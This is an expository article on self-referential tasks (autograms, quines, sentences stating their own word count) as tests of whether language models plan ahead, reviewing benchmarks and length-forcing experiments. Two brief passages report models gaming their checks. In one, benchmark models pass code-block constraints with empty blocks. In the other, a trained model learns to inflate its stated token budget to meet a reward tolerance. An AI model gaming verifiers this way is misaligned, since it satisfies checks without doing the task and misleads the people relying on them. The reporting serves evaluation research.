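# Self-referential constraint tasks as tests of whether language models reason about their own continuation

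## What a self-referential constraint is, and what counts as a solution

A self-referential constraint is one in which what an answer must say or do depends on the finished answer itself. An example is a request for a paragraph that correctly states its own word count. The writer picks the number, which becomes part of the text it describes. A request for a paragraph of exactly fifty words is an ordinary constraint, because the person asking supplies the number. Other self-referential tasks include writing a sentence that correctly lists how many of each letter it contains and writing a program that prints its own code.

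Puzzles of this kind are older than language models. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote about self-reference in his Scientific American column in January 1981 and published a sequel in January 1982. The sequel included a sentence by Lee Sallows with a correct count of its own letters and punctuation marks. Sallows later coined the word "autogram" for a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains, with the numbers written as words. Hofstadter had already coined the word "quine", after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, for a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code.

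These puzzles can also be used to test language models. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a correct early claim about the answer suggests that the model already had some information about the rest. It is harder to tell whether solving these tasks requires a model to represent what it is about to write.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, describe the usual procedure: the model samples one token at a time, and each token comes from a single forward pass, meaning one run of computation through the network. The new token joins the text and the next pass begins. In symbols, the probability of a text is a product,

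p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where each factor depends only on the tokens before it. This is autoregressive generation. It forces a model to commit to its choices in order, as Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, point out, and makes earlier choices difficult to revisit. The text a model has yet to write, given what stands so far, is its continuation.

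A reply might open with "This text contains exactly 48 words". When the model samples the numeral, it has written four words, and 43 more must follow the numeral for the claim to be true. The model can't change the numeral later. The same claim is much easier to get right at the end of the reply, because the model has already written nearly all the words it describes.

The product formula allows a correct early claim because it can represent any probability distribution over texts, including one in which every opening numeral matches the length of what follows. The difficulty is in computing a match. Either the pass that picks the numeral uses information about the later text, or the later passes fit the text to the numeral. A reader who sees only the finished reply cannot tell which happened. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) raises the more general question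 of whether the company's own model, Claude, which writes one word at a time, only predicts the next word or sometimes plans ahead.

Many models also write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they can use this text to draft, count and revise. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as able to "think out loud" in this way. A claim in the first line of an answer may therefore come after a complete draft of that answer, and a tester who looks only at the answer would misjudge how early the model made the claim.

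A minority of models do not write strictly from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a corrupted sequence, often all blanks, and refine many positions in parallel over several steps, so they do not necessarily produce the first line of a text first. Bertolani and colleagues, who compared several diffusion models with conventional ones, describe autoregressive generation as still the dominant method.

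### Claims as fixed points

Take the sentence "This sentence has N letters", with N spelled out as a word. The other four words have 4 + 8 + 3 + 7 = 22 letters. If L(N) is the number of letters in the name of N, ignoring hyphens, then a writer who puts N in the blank gets a sentence whose true letter count is

f(N) = 22 + L(N).

The sentence is true exactly when f(N) = N. Such an N is called a fixed point of f, because f returns it unchanged. Here, this means that a claim about the text is still true once the claim is part of the text.

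Names of numbers below one hundred have three to twelve letters, so f(N) must lie between 25 and 34. Larger numbers can't be fixed points because their names are far too short for f(N) to equal N. That leaves ten candidates. The table gives the true count for each, along with the counts for a near-identical sentence that begins with "My" instead of "This". That sentence has 20 letters besides those in the number's name, so its candidates lie between 23 and 32.

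| Claimed N | Letters in the name of N | True count in "This sentence has N letters" | True count in "My sentence has N letters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 11 | 33 | 31 |
| 24 | 10 | 32 | 30 |
| 25 | 10 | 32 | 30 |
| 26 | 9 | 31 | 29 |
| 27 | 11 | 33 | 31 |
| 28 | 11 | 33 | 31 |
| 29 | 10 | 32 | 30 |
| 30 | 6 | 28 | 26 |
| 31 | 9 | **31** | 29 |
| 32 | 9 | 31 | 29 |
| 33 | 11 | **33** | 31 |
| 34 | 10 | 32 | 30 |

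"This sentence has thirty-one letters" is true, and so is "This sentence has thirty-three letters". No other number works.

A writer without the table could find a solution by repeated substitution, that is, by guessing a value, counting the letters, writing the count into the blank and counting again. A first guess of twenty-five gives a sentence with 32 letters. Writing thirty-two gives 31, and thirty-one gives 31 again, so the process stops. A first guess of thirty gives 28, and twenty-eight gives 33, which is the other solution.

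The sentence that begins with "My" has no solution, because the true count in the last column of the table never equals the claimed number. Starting from thirty and substituting each count back into the sentence gives 26, then 29, then 30 again, and every other starting value eventually enters the same loop. A reader could not tell from how the two sentences look that only one of them can be completed truthfully.

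A page on self-reference from Monash University sorts the possible outcomes of repeated description into convergence, cycling and divergence. The letter-count sentences can only converge or cycle, because after a few rounds every value stays in a narrow band, so some value must recur. Divergence requires descriptions that keep growing, such as when each new sentence quotes the previous one in full.

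The number of solutions depends on the wording. Futility Closet (2023) published a reader's observation that "this phrase contains thirty-five letters" is the only correct sentence of its form. The reader reports one solution for the Italian equivalent, with thirty-seven, and none in French or German. The English phrase has 25 letters outside the number. Changing "has" to "contains" in the unsolvable sentence above gives the same count, so "My sentence contains thirty-five letters" is also true. A prompt that fixes the words "My sentence has" therefore has no solution, but one that only asks for a sentence stating its own letter count can be solved by changing the other words.

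When the writer can choose the rest of the text freely, there may be no limit on the number of solutions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) includes a task in which the reply must contain the phrase "This text contains exactly N words", with N as a numeral, and must have N words in total. The phrase alone is a correct reply with N = 6, and any larger N works if the reply includes N − 6 other words.

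Repeated substitution can also miss solutions that exist. In *Self-documenting Sentences*, Bogomolny discusses a puzzle by Raphael Robinson in which a sentence with ten blanks must give the number of times each digit from 0 to 9 occurs in it, including the digits written in the blanks. Starting with a 1 in every blank, three rounds of substitution produce a correct answer of eleven 1s, two 2s and one of every other digit. Seven 1s, three 2s, two 3s, two 7s and one of each remaining digit is also correct. From some starting points, however, the process settles into a cycle, and Bogomolny notes that certain solutions are "repelling", meaning that the iterations never reach them. A failed search by substitution is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible. For the letter-count sentences, checking all ten candidates shows whether a solution exists.

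### Verifiers and impossible tasks

These tasks may have no solution, one, several or an unlimited number, so a tester must know which case applies before interpreting a model's reply. Any model will fail a task that has no solution. If a task has unlimited solutions, success may show only that the model picked a convenient one.

The tester also needs a verifier, a program that decides by fixed rules whether an answer meets a constraint. Vasileva used one for each of 36 kinds of constraint, with no language model as judge, and ran the tests on 15 models. The rules have to define terms that are ambiguous in ordinary speech. In this benchmark a word is any run of characters between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" is one word. A different definition would change the true count and therefore which answers are correct.

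The verifier must also identify where the answer starts and stops. Vasileva asked models to wrap their answers in tags and scored only the text inside, or the full response if the tags were missing. Twelve of the models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in only 47% of its replies. A stray introductory remark doesn't affect many constraints, but it invalidates a claimed word count by adding words that the model may not have meant to include.

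It can be easy to misjudge whether a combination of constraints is solvable. Vasileva tried to screen out combinations that no text could satisfy, and separately included some deliberately impossible ones, such as a ban on the letter "e" together with a demand for the word "telephone". The screening rejects any prompt that pairs the self-counting phrase with a rule against repeating words, on the grounds that the phrase leads to repetition. But "Solar panels cut emissions. This text contains exactly 10 words." has ten words, all different, and meets both rules as published. The benchmark also has a list of nine pairs that it always blocks, but the list omits the self-counting phrase combined with a ban on digits, which no reply can satisfy because the phrase must contain a numeral.

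These are small flaws in a large benchmark, and the first only removes some usable prompts, but they matter more for refusals. Vasileva found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed, while the Llama models and Grok 4.1 refused fewer than 1%. The stronger GPT-5.5 refused 17%, which Vasileva takes as a sign that better models learn to tell impossible prompts from difficult ones. This reading is plausible, but it relies on the labels being correct, since refusing a prompt labelled solvable is the right answer if the prompt is actually impossible.

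### How much the claim changes the text

The tasks differ in feedback, the degree to which writing down a claimed value changes the true value. The self-counting phrase with a numeral has no feedback. Both 48 and 4,800 count as one word, so the true count doesn't change if the rest of the text is fixed. The instruction to use a numeral matters because spelling out the number would introduce a little feedback, since "ninety-nine" is one word under the benchmark's rule and "one hundred" is two.

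When a sentence spells out its own letter count, changing the number can change the count. Replacing "thirty" with "thirty-one", for example, adds three letters. The writer has only one unknown to solve for, a number that is correct when its own letters are included. The spelling of the number can change the total only within a narrow range, as the table shows, and a person can work through the possibilities with pencil and paper.

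An autogram can have as many as 26 unknowns, one for each letter of the alphabet, and they are linked. Suppose a writer corrects one entry from "seven" to "eight". The sentence loses an s, a v, an n and an e, and gains an i, a g, an h and a t. The true totals of those eight letters have changed, so any of their entries that were right before are now wrong. Correcting them changes further totals. Robinson's digit puzzle has the same structure on a smaller scale, with the advantage that a numeral adds only a digit or two.

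A quine adds a step to direct self-description. An interpreter, the program that executes code, runs the text, and the output must match the text character for character. If R(P) is the output of running program P, a quine is a solution of R(P) = P. Changing even a space or a quotation mark in the code can change the output, which must then match the changed code.

The ordering is by feedback and need not match difficulty. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a quine exists in every general-purpose programming language, and a standard construction produces one. An autogram with a given opening may not exist, and a writer may have to search through a great many combinations of counts to find out.

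## Ways a language model can make its answer true of itself

Finding an autogram usually takes a search, but a language model can sometimes produce a text that is true of itself with much less effort. It may remember a solution, write a text and then describe it, or pick a value and write text to fit it. It may also work on a draft in its visible reasoning, or run a program. The remaining route is look-ahead, in which the model uses an internal representation of later text to choose an early word. Only look-ahead requires the model to represent its continuation before writing it, so a correct answer is good evidence of such a representation only if the tester can rule out the other routes.

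### What each route requires

A model can answer by recall only if it has memorised a solution and the prompt is close enough to bring it up. The sentence "this phrase contains thirty-five letters" is on a public website, and programmers have published many quines. A model that reproduces one of these doesn't need to count anything.

A model that uses the report method writes first and then describes the result. It has to measure text it can already read and allow for the few words the claim itself adds. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) describes a way to test the measuring skill separately. Each model writes summaries to random target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens, then gets its own summaries back and estimates their lengths. The experimenters compare the error in these estimates with the error in hitting the targets, since a model could be good at one task and bad at the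 other.

Commitment means stating a value first and then writing text to fit it. The model doesn't need to predict the length, since 48 is as good a choice as 73, but it does need to keep a running count and stop at the right word. Counting seems to be the hard part. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports tests in which GPT-4.1 had to write texts of an exact length, with targets from 1 to 1,000. It hit the target 1.9% of the time with a plain request and 94.2% of the time with a prompt that had it write countdown markers as it went. The prompt supplied the number, but a model that picks its own number must also write to an exact length. It can't simply leave the markers in its answer, because a verifier may count them as words.

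Developers can also train a model to do what it says it will do. In *Think in Blocks*, Zhu, Chen and Mao (2025) trained a model to declare how many blocks of reasoning it will write and then write that many, with a penalty for any difference between the two numbers. A separator between blocks makes them much easier to count than words.

A model can commit to a claim and then make it true only if it can adjust the text after the claim. In "This sentence has N letters", only the fixed word "letters" follows the number, so the model can't compensate for a wrong N.

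With visible reasoning, a model can write a draft, count it, correct the claim and count again. This requires accurate counting and enough room to reason. Vasileva tested two kinds of extra work, each on three models, using prompts that combined several constraints. Planning before writing did not consistently raise the number of constraints the models could handle. Checking and revising their own output raised the share of fully correct answers by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not improve it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Revision may have helped more than planning because a draft, unlike a plan, contains the words that a model has to count. This evidence is indirect, though, because self-counting was only one of many constraint types in the benchmark.

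A model that can run code has to state the constraint precisely enough for a program to do the counting and search for a solution. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote programs that steered a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. The task was to write sentences under ordinary constraints, such as an exact number of characters or a given word in a given position. Alone, the small model passed 4% of the time and GPT-4o 24%. With GPT-4o's programs, the small model passed 81% or 87% of the time, depending on the search method. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 95% without a program. The search produced the small model's gain without changing its ability to foresee what it would write.

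Look-ahead requires a model to represent later text internally, and that representation must affect its choice of an early word. Researchers have found signals of future length inside models, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that changing such a signal changes the length of the answer.

A diffusion model can fix later parts of its answer before earlier ones. DiffusionGemma fills the unused positions at the end of a response with padding tokens. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the probabilities the model assigns to padding imply an accurate estimate of the response's length before the wording is settled. Such a model could fix the length first and then write the correct number in its first line, so the early position of the claim is weaker evidence of foresight than it would be in a model that writes from left to right.

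### The ideal rule for choosing the next token

If C is the event that the finished text meets the constraint, the ideal way to choose each token follows from Bayes' rule:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, C) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p(C | x₁, …, xₜ) / p(C | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Given that the constraint will be met, the probability of a next token equals its ordinary probability times the chance of success after it, divided by the chance of success before it. A token that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as likely, and a token that makes success impossible gets a probability of zero. If success is possible, a model that followed this rule at every step would always succeed, and the relative probabilities of the successful texts would stay the same.

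Suppose a model has written "This text contains exactly" and is choosing among three numerals. The numbers in this table are invented. The third column describes a model that ignores the numeral after writing it and tends to write about 47 words. The last column describes a model that adjusts the length of its text to match the numeral.

| Numeral | Ordinary probability | Chance of success if the model ignores the numeral | Probability under the rule for that model | Chance of success if the model writes to fit |
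|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 47 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

For the model that ignores the numeral, the chance of success before it chooses a number is 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.051. The rule therefore multiplies the probability of 47 by 0.15/0.051, or almost three. Applying the rule requires the figures in the third column, which describe the model's own continuations. For example, 0.15 is the probability that this particular model will write a text of exactly 47 words after writing "47". A model with different habits would have different figures.

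Calculating the exact chance of success is usually infeasible. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) point out in *TRACE Back from the Future* that it is a sum over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible continuations of 60 tokens.

Engineers who want to control a model's output therefore approximate the sum. *FUDGE* (2021) uses a separate predictor that reads the beginning of a text and estimates whether the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality. Weng and colleagues instead build a simpler statistical model that imitates the language model, then sum exactly over the simpler model's continuations. Grand and colleagues' search programs extend many partial texts in parallel, and one version repeatedly drops the unpromising ones and copies the rest. *Semantic Probabilistic Control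 of Language Models* (2025) describes the general need to "look ahead" at every step. These methods do the forecasting outside the language model's ordinary next-token choice, so their success doesn't show that a model makes such forecasts unaided.

A system can even get the same result without forecasting, by generating whole replies, checking each one and throwing away the failures. The replies that survive follow the ideal distribution, but this can take many attempts. The model in the table that ignores its numeral would need about 20 per success. When Grand and colleagues let the small Llama model make 32 attempts per sentence task and checked them afterwards, its pass rate rose only from 4% to 11%.

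Commitment removes most of the need for self-knowledge. If the model will write to fit whatever numeral it has chosen, the chance of success is 0.90 both before the choice and after each numeral. The ratio of the two is one, so the rule leaves the ordinary probabilities unchanged. The model can pick a number out of habit, without any information about what it will say. It still has to forecast the last few words, because with three words left it must not begin a clause that needs six. Commitment helps much less with autograms, since most of the text that follows one count consists of other counts.

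### Tests that separate the routes

A tester interested in look-ahead should first withhold tools and visible reasoning, so that the model can't draft its answer beforehand. Visible reasoning can be hard to prevent. Vasileva's prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, but some models wrote it anyway, and it either ended up in the scored text or used up the token limit. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second among the 15 models when its limit increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. A tester who sets a tight limit to suppress reasoning may therefore only cut answers short.

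New wording guards against recall only if it changes the correct answer. Suppose a model has memorised "this phrase contains thirty-five letters". Changing the opening to "My sentence contains" would not expose the memorisation, because "thirty-five" is also correct there. With "This sentence contains", the only correct numbers are thirty-six and thirty-eight, so the memorised answer is wrong.

Versions of the task with no solution, such as "My sentence has N letters", show whether a model checks its answer. A model that tries the candidates in its reasoning or with code can discover that none works, while a model that guesses or relies on memory will probably supply a number. When the impossibility comes from a conflict between two instructions, the result also depends on which one the model drops. No model passed any of Vasileva's 444 impossible prompts, but the models dropped constraints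 in a consistent order. When a ban on digits clashed with a rule about the sum of the integers in the text, they obeyed the ban in 91% of cases and never satisfied the sum rule.

When the claim comes at the end of the answer instead of the start, the model can base it on text it has already written. If a model is accurate at the end but not at the start, it can measure a text but can't reliably predict its length or write to fit a stated length. If it is equally accurate in both places, it has some way to make early claims come true, though the comparison doesn't show which one.

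The tester can also have one model continue a text that another began. Suppose model A writes "This text contains exactly 48 words" and model B writes the rest. If A chose 48 because of what A was likely to write, B should match the number less often than A does. If A relied on commitment, B can match the number as often as A does by working from the visible text, as long as B counts equally well. The tester therefore needs to know how often B succeeds with its own openings.

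Models may react to text they did not write, which complicates this test. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes questions for asking a model whether it wrote its previous messages or someone inserted them. One version mentions possible tampering and another doesn't, since the wording could raise suspicion. A tester could ask similar questions in a separate copy of the conversation so that they don't affect the answer under study.

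### Forcing a different number

The most direct way to distinguish commitment from prediction is to change the number and see whether the length follows. The tester lets a model begin its answer, replaces the numeral it chose with another one, and has it continue from there. After many trials with different numerals, the tester fits a line

L = a + bF,

where F is the forced number, L is the actual length and b is the slope. A slope near 1 means that each extra word in the claim produces about one extra word of text, as commitment predicts. A slope near 0 means that the length doesn't depend on the claim, as one would expect if the model's original number was a prediction.

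The next table uses invented results for a model that would normally claim 60 words and write about 60.

| Forced number | Length under commitment | Length under prediction | Length in a mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31 | 58 | 45 |
| 60 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| 90 | 89 | 59 | 75 |
| 120 | 118 | 62 | 90 |
| Slope | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The slope measures the number's influence on the text, not the number's accuracy. A model that always overran its number by ten words would have a slope of exactly 1 and never give a true answer. A slope near 0 is a sign of prediction only if the model's own, unforced numbers were accurate, because a model that guesses badly and then ignores its guess has the same slope. A slope of 0.5 could mean that every reply's length changes by half as much as the number, or that half the replies follow the number fully and the rest ignore it. The tester has to look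 at individual replies to distinguish these cases.

Drafting and recall can also produce a slope near 0. If a model has written a 60-word draft in its visible reasoning, it may copy that draft whatever number the tester inserts, which would look like look-ahead. A forced-number result is therefore much easier to interpret when the model had no chance to draft and the text is new.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SelfBudgeter*, ran a test of this kind, although their aim was to shorten the reasoning of models that solve mathematics problems. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to state a token budget and then write a solution of about that length. The budget came before any reasoning, so the model had no draft to copy. They then filled in the budget themselves, using 13 values from 50 to 2,000 tokens, and measured the average length of the solutions. Length rose linearly with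 the forced budget, with a slope they describe as "moderate", and the intercept was larger for the harder of two problem sets. The budget clearly influenced the length of the solutions, but so did the difficulty of the problems.

The same study shows why forcing the budget matters. When the model chose its own budgets, the slope was 1.025 on the harder set and 0.793 on the easier one. Nearly perfect commitment would produce a slope near 1, but so would merely predicting the length well, because hard problems call for large budgets and long solutions. Forcing the number breaks the link between the budget and the problem's difficulty.

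Training complicates the result further, because Li and colleagues rewarded agreement between budget and length, which the model could achieve by changing either one. With a fixed, tight tolerance, the budget quickly collapsed to the length of the response. With a fixed, loose tolerance, the model learned late in training to inflate its budget and write towards the bottom of the permitted range. The agreement was also approximate, with about 65% of responses coming within 20% of the budgets the model had chosen, which would fail a verifier that requires an exact count.

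How the tester forces the number may matter too. A number far from any the model would have chosen makes the text unusual, and the model may treat it as a mistake. Zhu and colleagues control their block counts more gently. The user sets a permitted range, the software removes all numbers outside it, and the model samples from the rest. With a moderate range, the number stays fairly close to what the model might have written by itself.

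A tester can also detect commitment without forcing anything, by comparing the stated number first with the text that followed it and then with an answer the same model wrote to the same prompt in a separate run. If the number has no effect on the text, the average error should be the same in both comparisons, because the model chose the number using only the prompt and the text so far. A smaller error for the text that followed the number is a sign of commitment.

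In *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023) had models estimate the length of their answers to 175 instructions. They compared each estimate with the answer that followed it and with a separate answer from a prompt that did not ask for an estimate. GPT-4's estimates were off by an average of 22 words for the answers that followed and 100 for the separate ones. The errors were 37 and 63 words for Claude, and 94 and 92 for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Claude tailored their answers to the stated length, while Vicuna almost ignored it. This is a reasonable reading, but asking for an estimate may itself have changed how much the models wrote.

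Models can be very inaccurate at estimating the length of their answers when they cannot write the answer to fit the estimate. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, also compared models' length estimates with answers from a separate run, using models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The correlation between estimated and actual length was near zero for base models, which had no training in following instructions, and only slightly better for most of the tuned ones. Simple predictors using the models' internal states did much better, so the models had information about length that their stated estimates did not reflect.

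These results come from models that are now old or small. Li and colleagues forced numbers on a small model they had trained to follow them, and the other two studies did not force numbers at all. A stronger test would require an exact count from a large model that has had no such training and is not allowed to write out its reasoning.

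## Answers that state their own length

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, includes an instruction to write "This text contains exactly N words" somewhere in the answer and make it true. The 15 models tested usually failed, most likely because they lose count of their words as they write. The self-reference seems to add little difficulty, because a model that can write to an exact length can choose any N and write that many words.

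### A word count of the model's own choosing

As explained earlier, the bare phrase is a correct answer with N = 6, and every larger number also works. If b words come before the phrase and a words come after it, the claim is true when

N = b + 6 + a.

The writer controls both a and b, so an instruction to write exactly 50 words is the same task with the target already chosen.

The instruction doesn't fix where the phrase stating the length goes, so a model can end with it and report the length of what it has written, or open with it and commit to a length. Putting the phrase in the middle requires both skills. For example, if a model writes 30 words and then uses a six-word phrase to claim a total of 50, it must write exactly 14 more.

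The verifier accepts the phrase stating the length anywhere in the answer, so a pass doesn't show that the model stated the length early. A test of look-ahead would have to require the phrase at the start.

The verifier also counts some things that a person wouldn't, such as a dash with a space on each side or the hyphen in front of a bullet point, because it treats anything between spaces as a word. A model could therefore fail by writing 50 ordinary words and one free-standing dash and stating its length as 50.

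However, the verifier scores only the constraints and ignores the quality of the answer, even though the prompts give a topic, such as a short essay about renewable energy. When self-counting is the only constraint, a model could pass every time with the six-word reply. Models took similar shortcuts elsewhere in the benchmark. When the task was to include a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% of the passing answers used empty ones. Vasileva checked the passing answers for such loopholes and listed four. The six-word reply isn't among them, which suggests that models rarely used it. Some of the failures may therefore come from models trying to write a useful essay, which is harder than what the verifier requires.

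### Pass rates

Vasileva gave each model 4,527 prompts, each with one to twelve constraints. This produced 314,108 checks of individual constraints, not counting those from deliberately impossible prompts. The temperature was 0, which makes a model always pick the most probable next token, except for GPT-5.5, which doesn't accept that setting.

The table compares self-counting with a related task, in which the word count must be divisible by a given number. The last column covers prompts whose constraints no text could satisfy all at once, though it could satisfy some of them.

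| Constraint | Alone | All solvable prompts | Eight or more constraints | Impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States its own word count | 22% | 13% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Word count divisible by a given number | 24% | 22% | 18.3% | 13.8% |

Luck may account for much of why divisibility looks like the more robust skill. A model that ignored the instruction would still pass a third of the time with a divisor of three and a quarter of the time with a divisor of four. Extra constraints don't lower those odds, so a pass rate that came mainly from luck would stay nearly flat, as this one does.

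Self-counting is better compared with the instruction to write an exact number of words, for which Vasileva set targets between 40 and 60. Across all loads, models passed at most 15% of these exact-count checks, close to the 13% for self-counting. On the impossible prompts, they passed 3.2% of exact-count checks and 3.0% of self-counting checks, a difference well within sampling error with about 1,700 checks of each kind. If self-reference were a serious obstacle, models should have done clearly worse at self-counting.

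This is only moderate evidence, because rates of 3% leave little room to measure whether one task is harder than the other. Self-counting could also have some extra difficulty that the results hide, since the model can choose a small, easy number, while the exact-count task sets a target of at least 40.

Vasileva's verifiers also give partial credit from 0 to 1. In an ordinary word-count task, for example, a 48-word answer earns about 0.96 when the target is 50. Self-counting answers averaged about 0.47, though only 13% passed. Vasileva takes such gaps as a sign that models understand a constraint but can't keep to it throughout the answer. This interpretation fits the other results, but a mixture of near misses and complete failures could equally produce an average of 0.47.

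The effect of adding constraints is less certain than the figure for self-counting alone. Vasileva's earlier version of the study, with 30 constraint types and 14 models, found that performance levelled off at about 16% under heavy loads. In the later version, average performance did not level off. With eight or more constraints, the pass rate for self-counting fell to about a third of its initial 22%. An appendix to the later version still lists self-counting among the constraints "immune" to load, because its pass rate falls by few percentage points per added constraint, but a rate that starts at 22% cannot fall by many points.

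### What the 22% leaves out

Some failures result from the token limit rather than from miscounting. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens for the whole response, including any reasoning they wrote out. Vasileva scored answers that were cut off at the limit so that models could get credit for constraints they had already met, but a truncated text will rarely have the length it claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on whole prompts fell below 50% at three constraints with the original limit, but not until five with a higher one.

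Missing answer tags also lower scores, because the verifier then counts the words of the entire response. Besides Gemini 3.1 Pro, this affected Kimi K2.6, which used the tags in 67% of its replies, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used them in 73%. DeepSeek passed 22.4% of individual checks and 22.4% of whole prompts, so it must nearly always have met either all of a prompt's constraints or none of them. Vasileva attributes this pattern to the missing tags. Refusals also count as failures because they don't contain the phrase, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused often.

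Verifier errors are a smaller concern. An audit of the 30-constraint version found no wrong verdicts for self-counting but several hundred for divisibility, mostly because models added a note saying they had met the constraint, and the note changed the word count.

The models also differ widely, which the 22% average doesn't show. GPT-5.5 passed 98.4% of its single-constraint prompts. If those prompts covered the 36 constraint types equally, its failures would equal 0.016 × 36, or about 0.58, of the prompts for one type. Even if all of them were on self-counting, GPT-5.5 would have passed about 42% of the self-counting prompts, almost twice the average. At the other end, Kimi K2.6 passed 48.4% of its single-constraint prompts. An average of 22% over 15 models could mean that all of them succeed about a fifth of the time, or that three nearly always succeed and the other twelve nearly always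 fail.

The most recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the benchmark are GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 was far ahead of the rest, so 22% is probably a poor guide to how later models would perform.

### How far prediction alone could go

Suppose a model opens with the phrase and then ignores the number it has written. It can succeed only by predicting its own length. Suppose also that, as far as the model can tell, the length follows a normal distribution with a mean of μ words and a standard deviation of σ. Its best strategy is to name μ, rounded to a whole number if necessary. If μ is already a whole number, the claim is true when the length falls within half a word of it, which has probability

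P = 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When σ is two words or more, this is roughly 0.4/σ.

| Standard deviation in words | Chance that the likeliest number is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 25 | 1.6% |

If a model could predict the length of a 50-word paragraph with an uncertainty of five words, that would be a respectable forecast, but its stated length would be exactly right only 8% of the time. Even with an uncertainty of one word, it would be wrong more often than right. Prediction alone is therefore a poor way to meet this constraint unless the answer is very short or the model knows its exact wording in advance.

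By the same formula, a success rate of 22% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 words. Models' estimates of their own length have been much less accurate. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 missed by 22 words on average, even on the answers it had partly fitted to its estimates. If those errors were normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 28 words and an exact match would occur 1.4% of the time. Those answers were not all short, and GPT-4 is an old model, but prediction alone seems unlikely to have produced most of the passes in Vasileva's data.

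Real errors don't follow a normal curve closely. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, by Juncheng Xie and Hung-yi Lee, includes a test in which models had to answer varied questions at an exact length. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, missed by 2.8 words on average. A normal curve with that average error would give 11% exact matches, but o4-mini got 46.9%. For GPT-4.1, the curve would give 3%, but the actual figure was 9.7%. The models apparently hit some targets exactly and missed others by a wide margin. So we can't infer from the 22% figure that a typical answer was within two words of its claim.

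A low success rate could also come from a consistent error instead of uncertainty. A model whose length has a standard deviation of one word, but which always claims two words more than its average length, succeeds only 6% of the time. Repeated attempts can help distinguish the two. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed in 34% of cases. Vasileva gave three models five attempts per prompt and found that, at best, the gain was about two-fifths of what independent attempts would produce, even though nearly all the texts were different. The study tested prompts in general, not self-counting in particular. Still, models that repeat their mistakes across different texts are probably making systematic errors.

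At temperature 0 the output is deterministic, so σ can only describe the model's uncertainty. Let g(N) be the total length of the answer the model would write after opening with the number N. The claim is true when N is a fixed point of g, meaning g(N) = N. If the model ignores the number, g is constant and exactly one claim with N ≥ 6 is correct. If it always fits its answer to the number, g(N) = N for every N ≥ 6 and all of these claims are correct. The forced-number test described earlier measures where a model lies between these extremes.

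### Counting as the obstacle

A model that can't predict the length of its answer has to count what it writes, either afterward or as it goes. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, tested both skills in five models. In the naming task, which tests the skill needed for the report method, the model saw a string of letters or words, often a single item repeated, and had to say how many there were. In the production task, which tests the skill needed for commitment, it had to write an item a given number of times. The numbers ran from 10 to 100.

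The instructions came in four versions. One told the model to count openly, using numbers or marks. Another said nothing about counting, a third allowed counting only "in your mind", and the last forbade it. When told to count openly, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors in any valid production trial. Llama 3.3 70B made one and GPT-4.1 made three. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, made 57. It had counted correctly in its reasoning but made mistakes when copying the items into its answer.

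Stating the length of a given string was harder than writing a string of a given length, even when models counted in their visible output. To number the items in a string, a model first has to copy them, and it may copy too many or too few. In one trial, GPT-4.1 copied the string incorrectly and then counted its copy correctly. A model that counts in its output may therefore do better by choosing a length first and writing to it than by stating the length after the answer is finished.

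The models almost never counted openly unless the prompt told them to. When it didn't, Hou and colleagues found systematic counting in only one production trial, by Gemini. They could see only the text the models returned, and GPT-5 may have counted in hidden reasoning. Even without an instruction to count, it gave perfect responses with strings of varied items. The other models' errors suggest that they relied on an approximate sense of quantity, which is enough to write about 50 words but not exactly 50. This sense was fairly accurate in Gemini and GPT-4.1.

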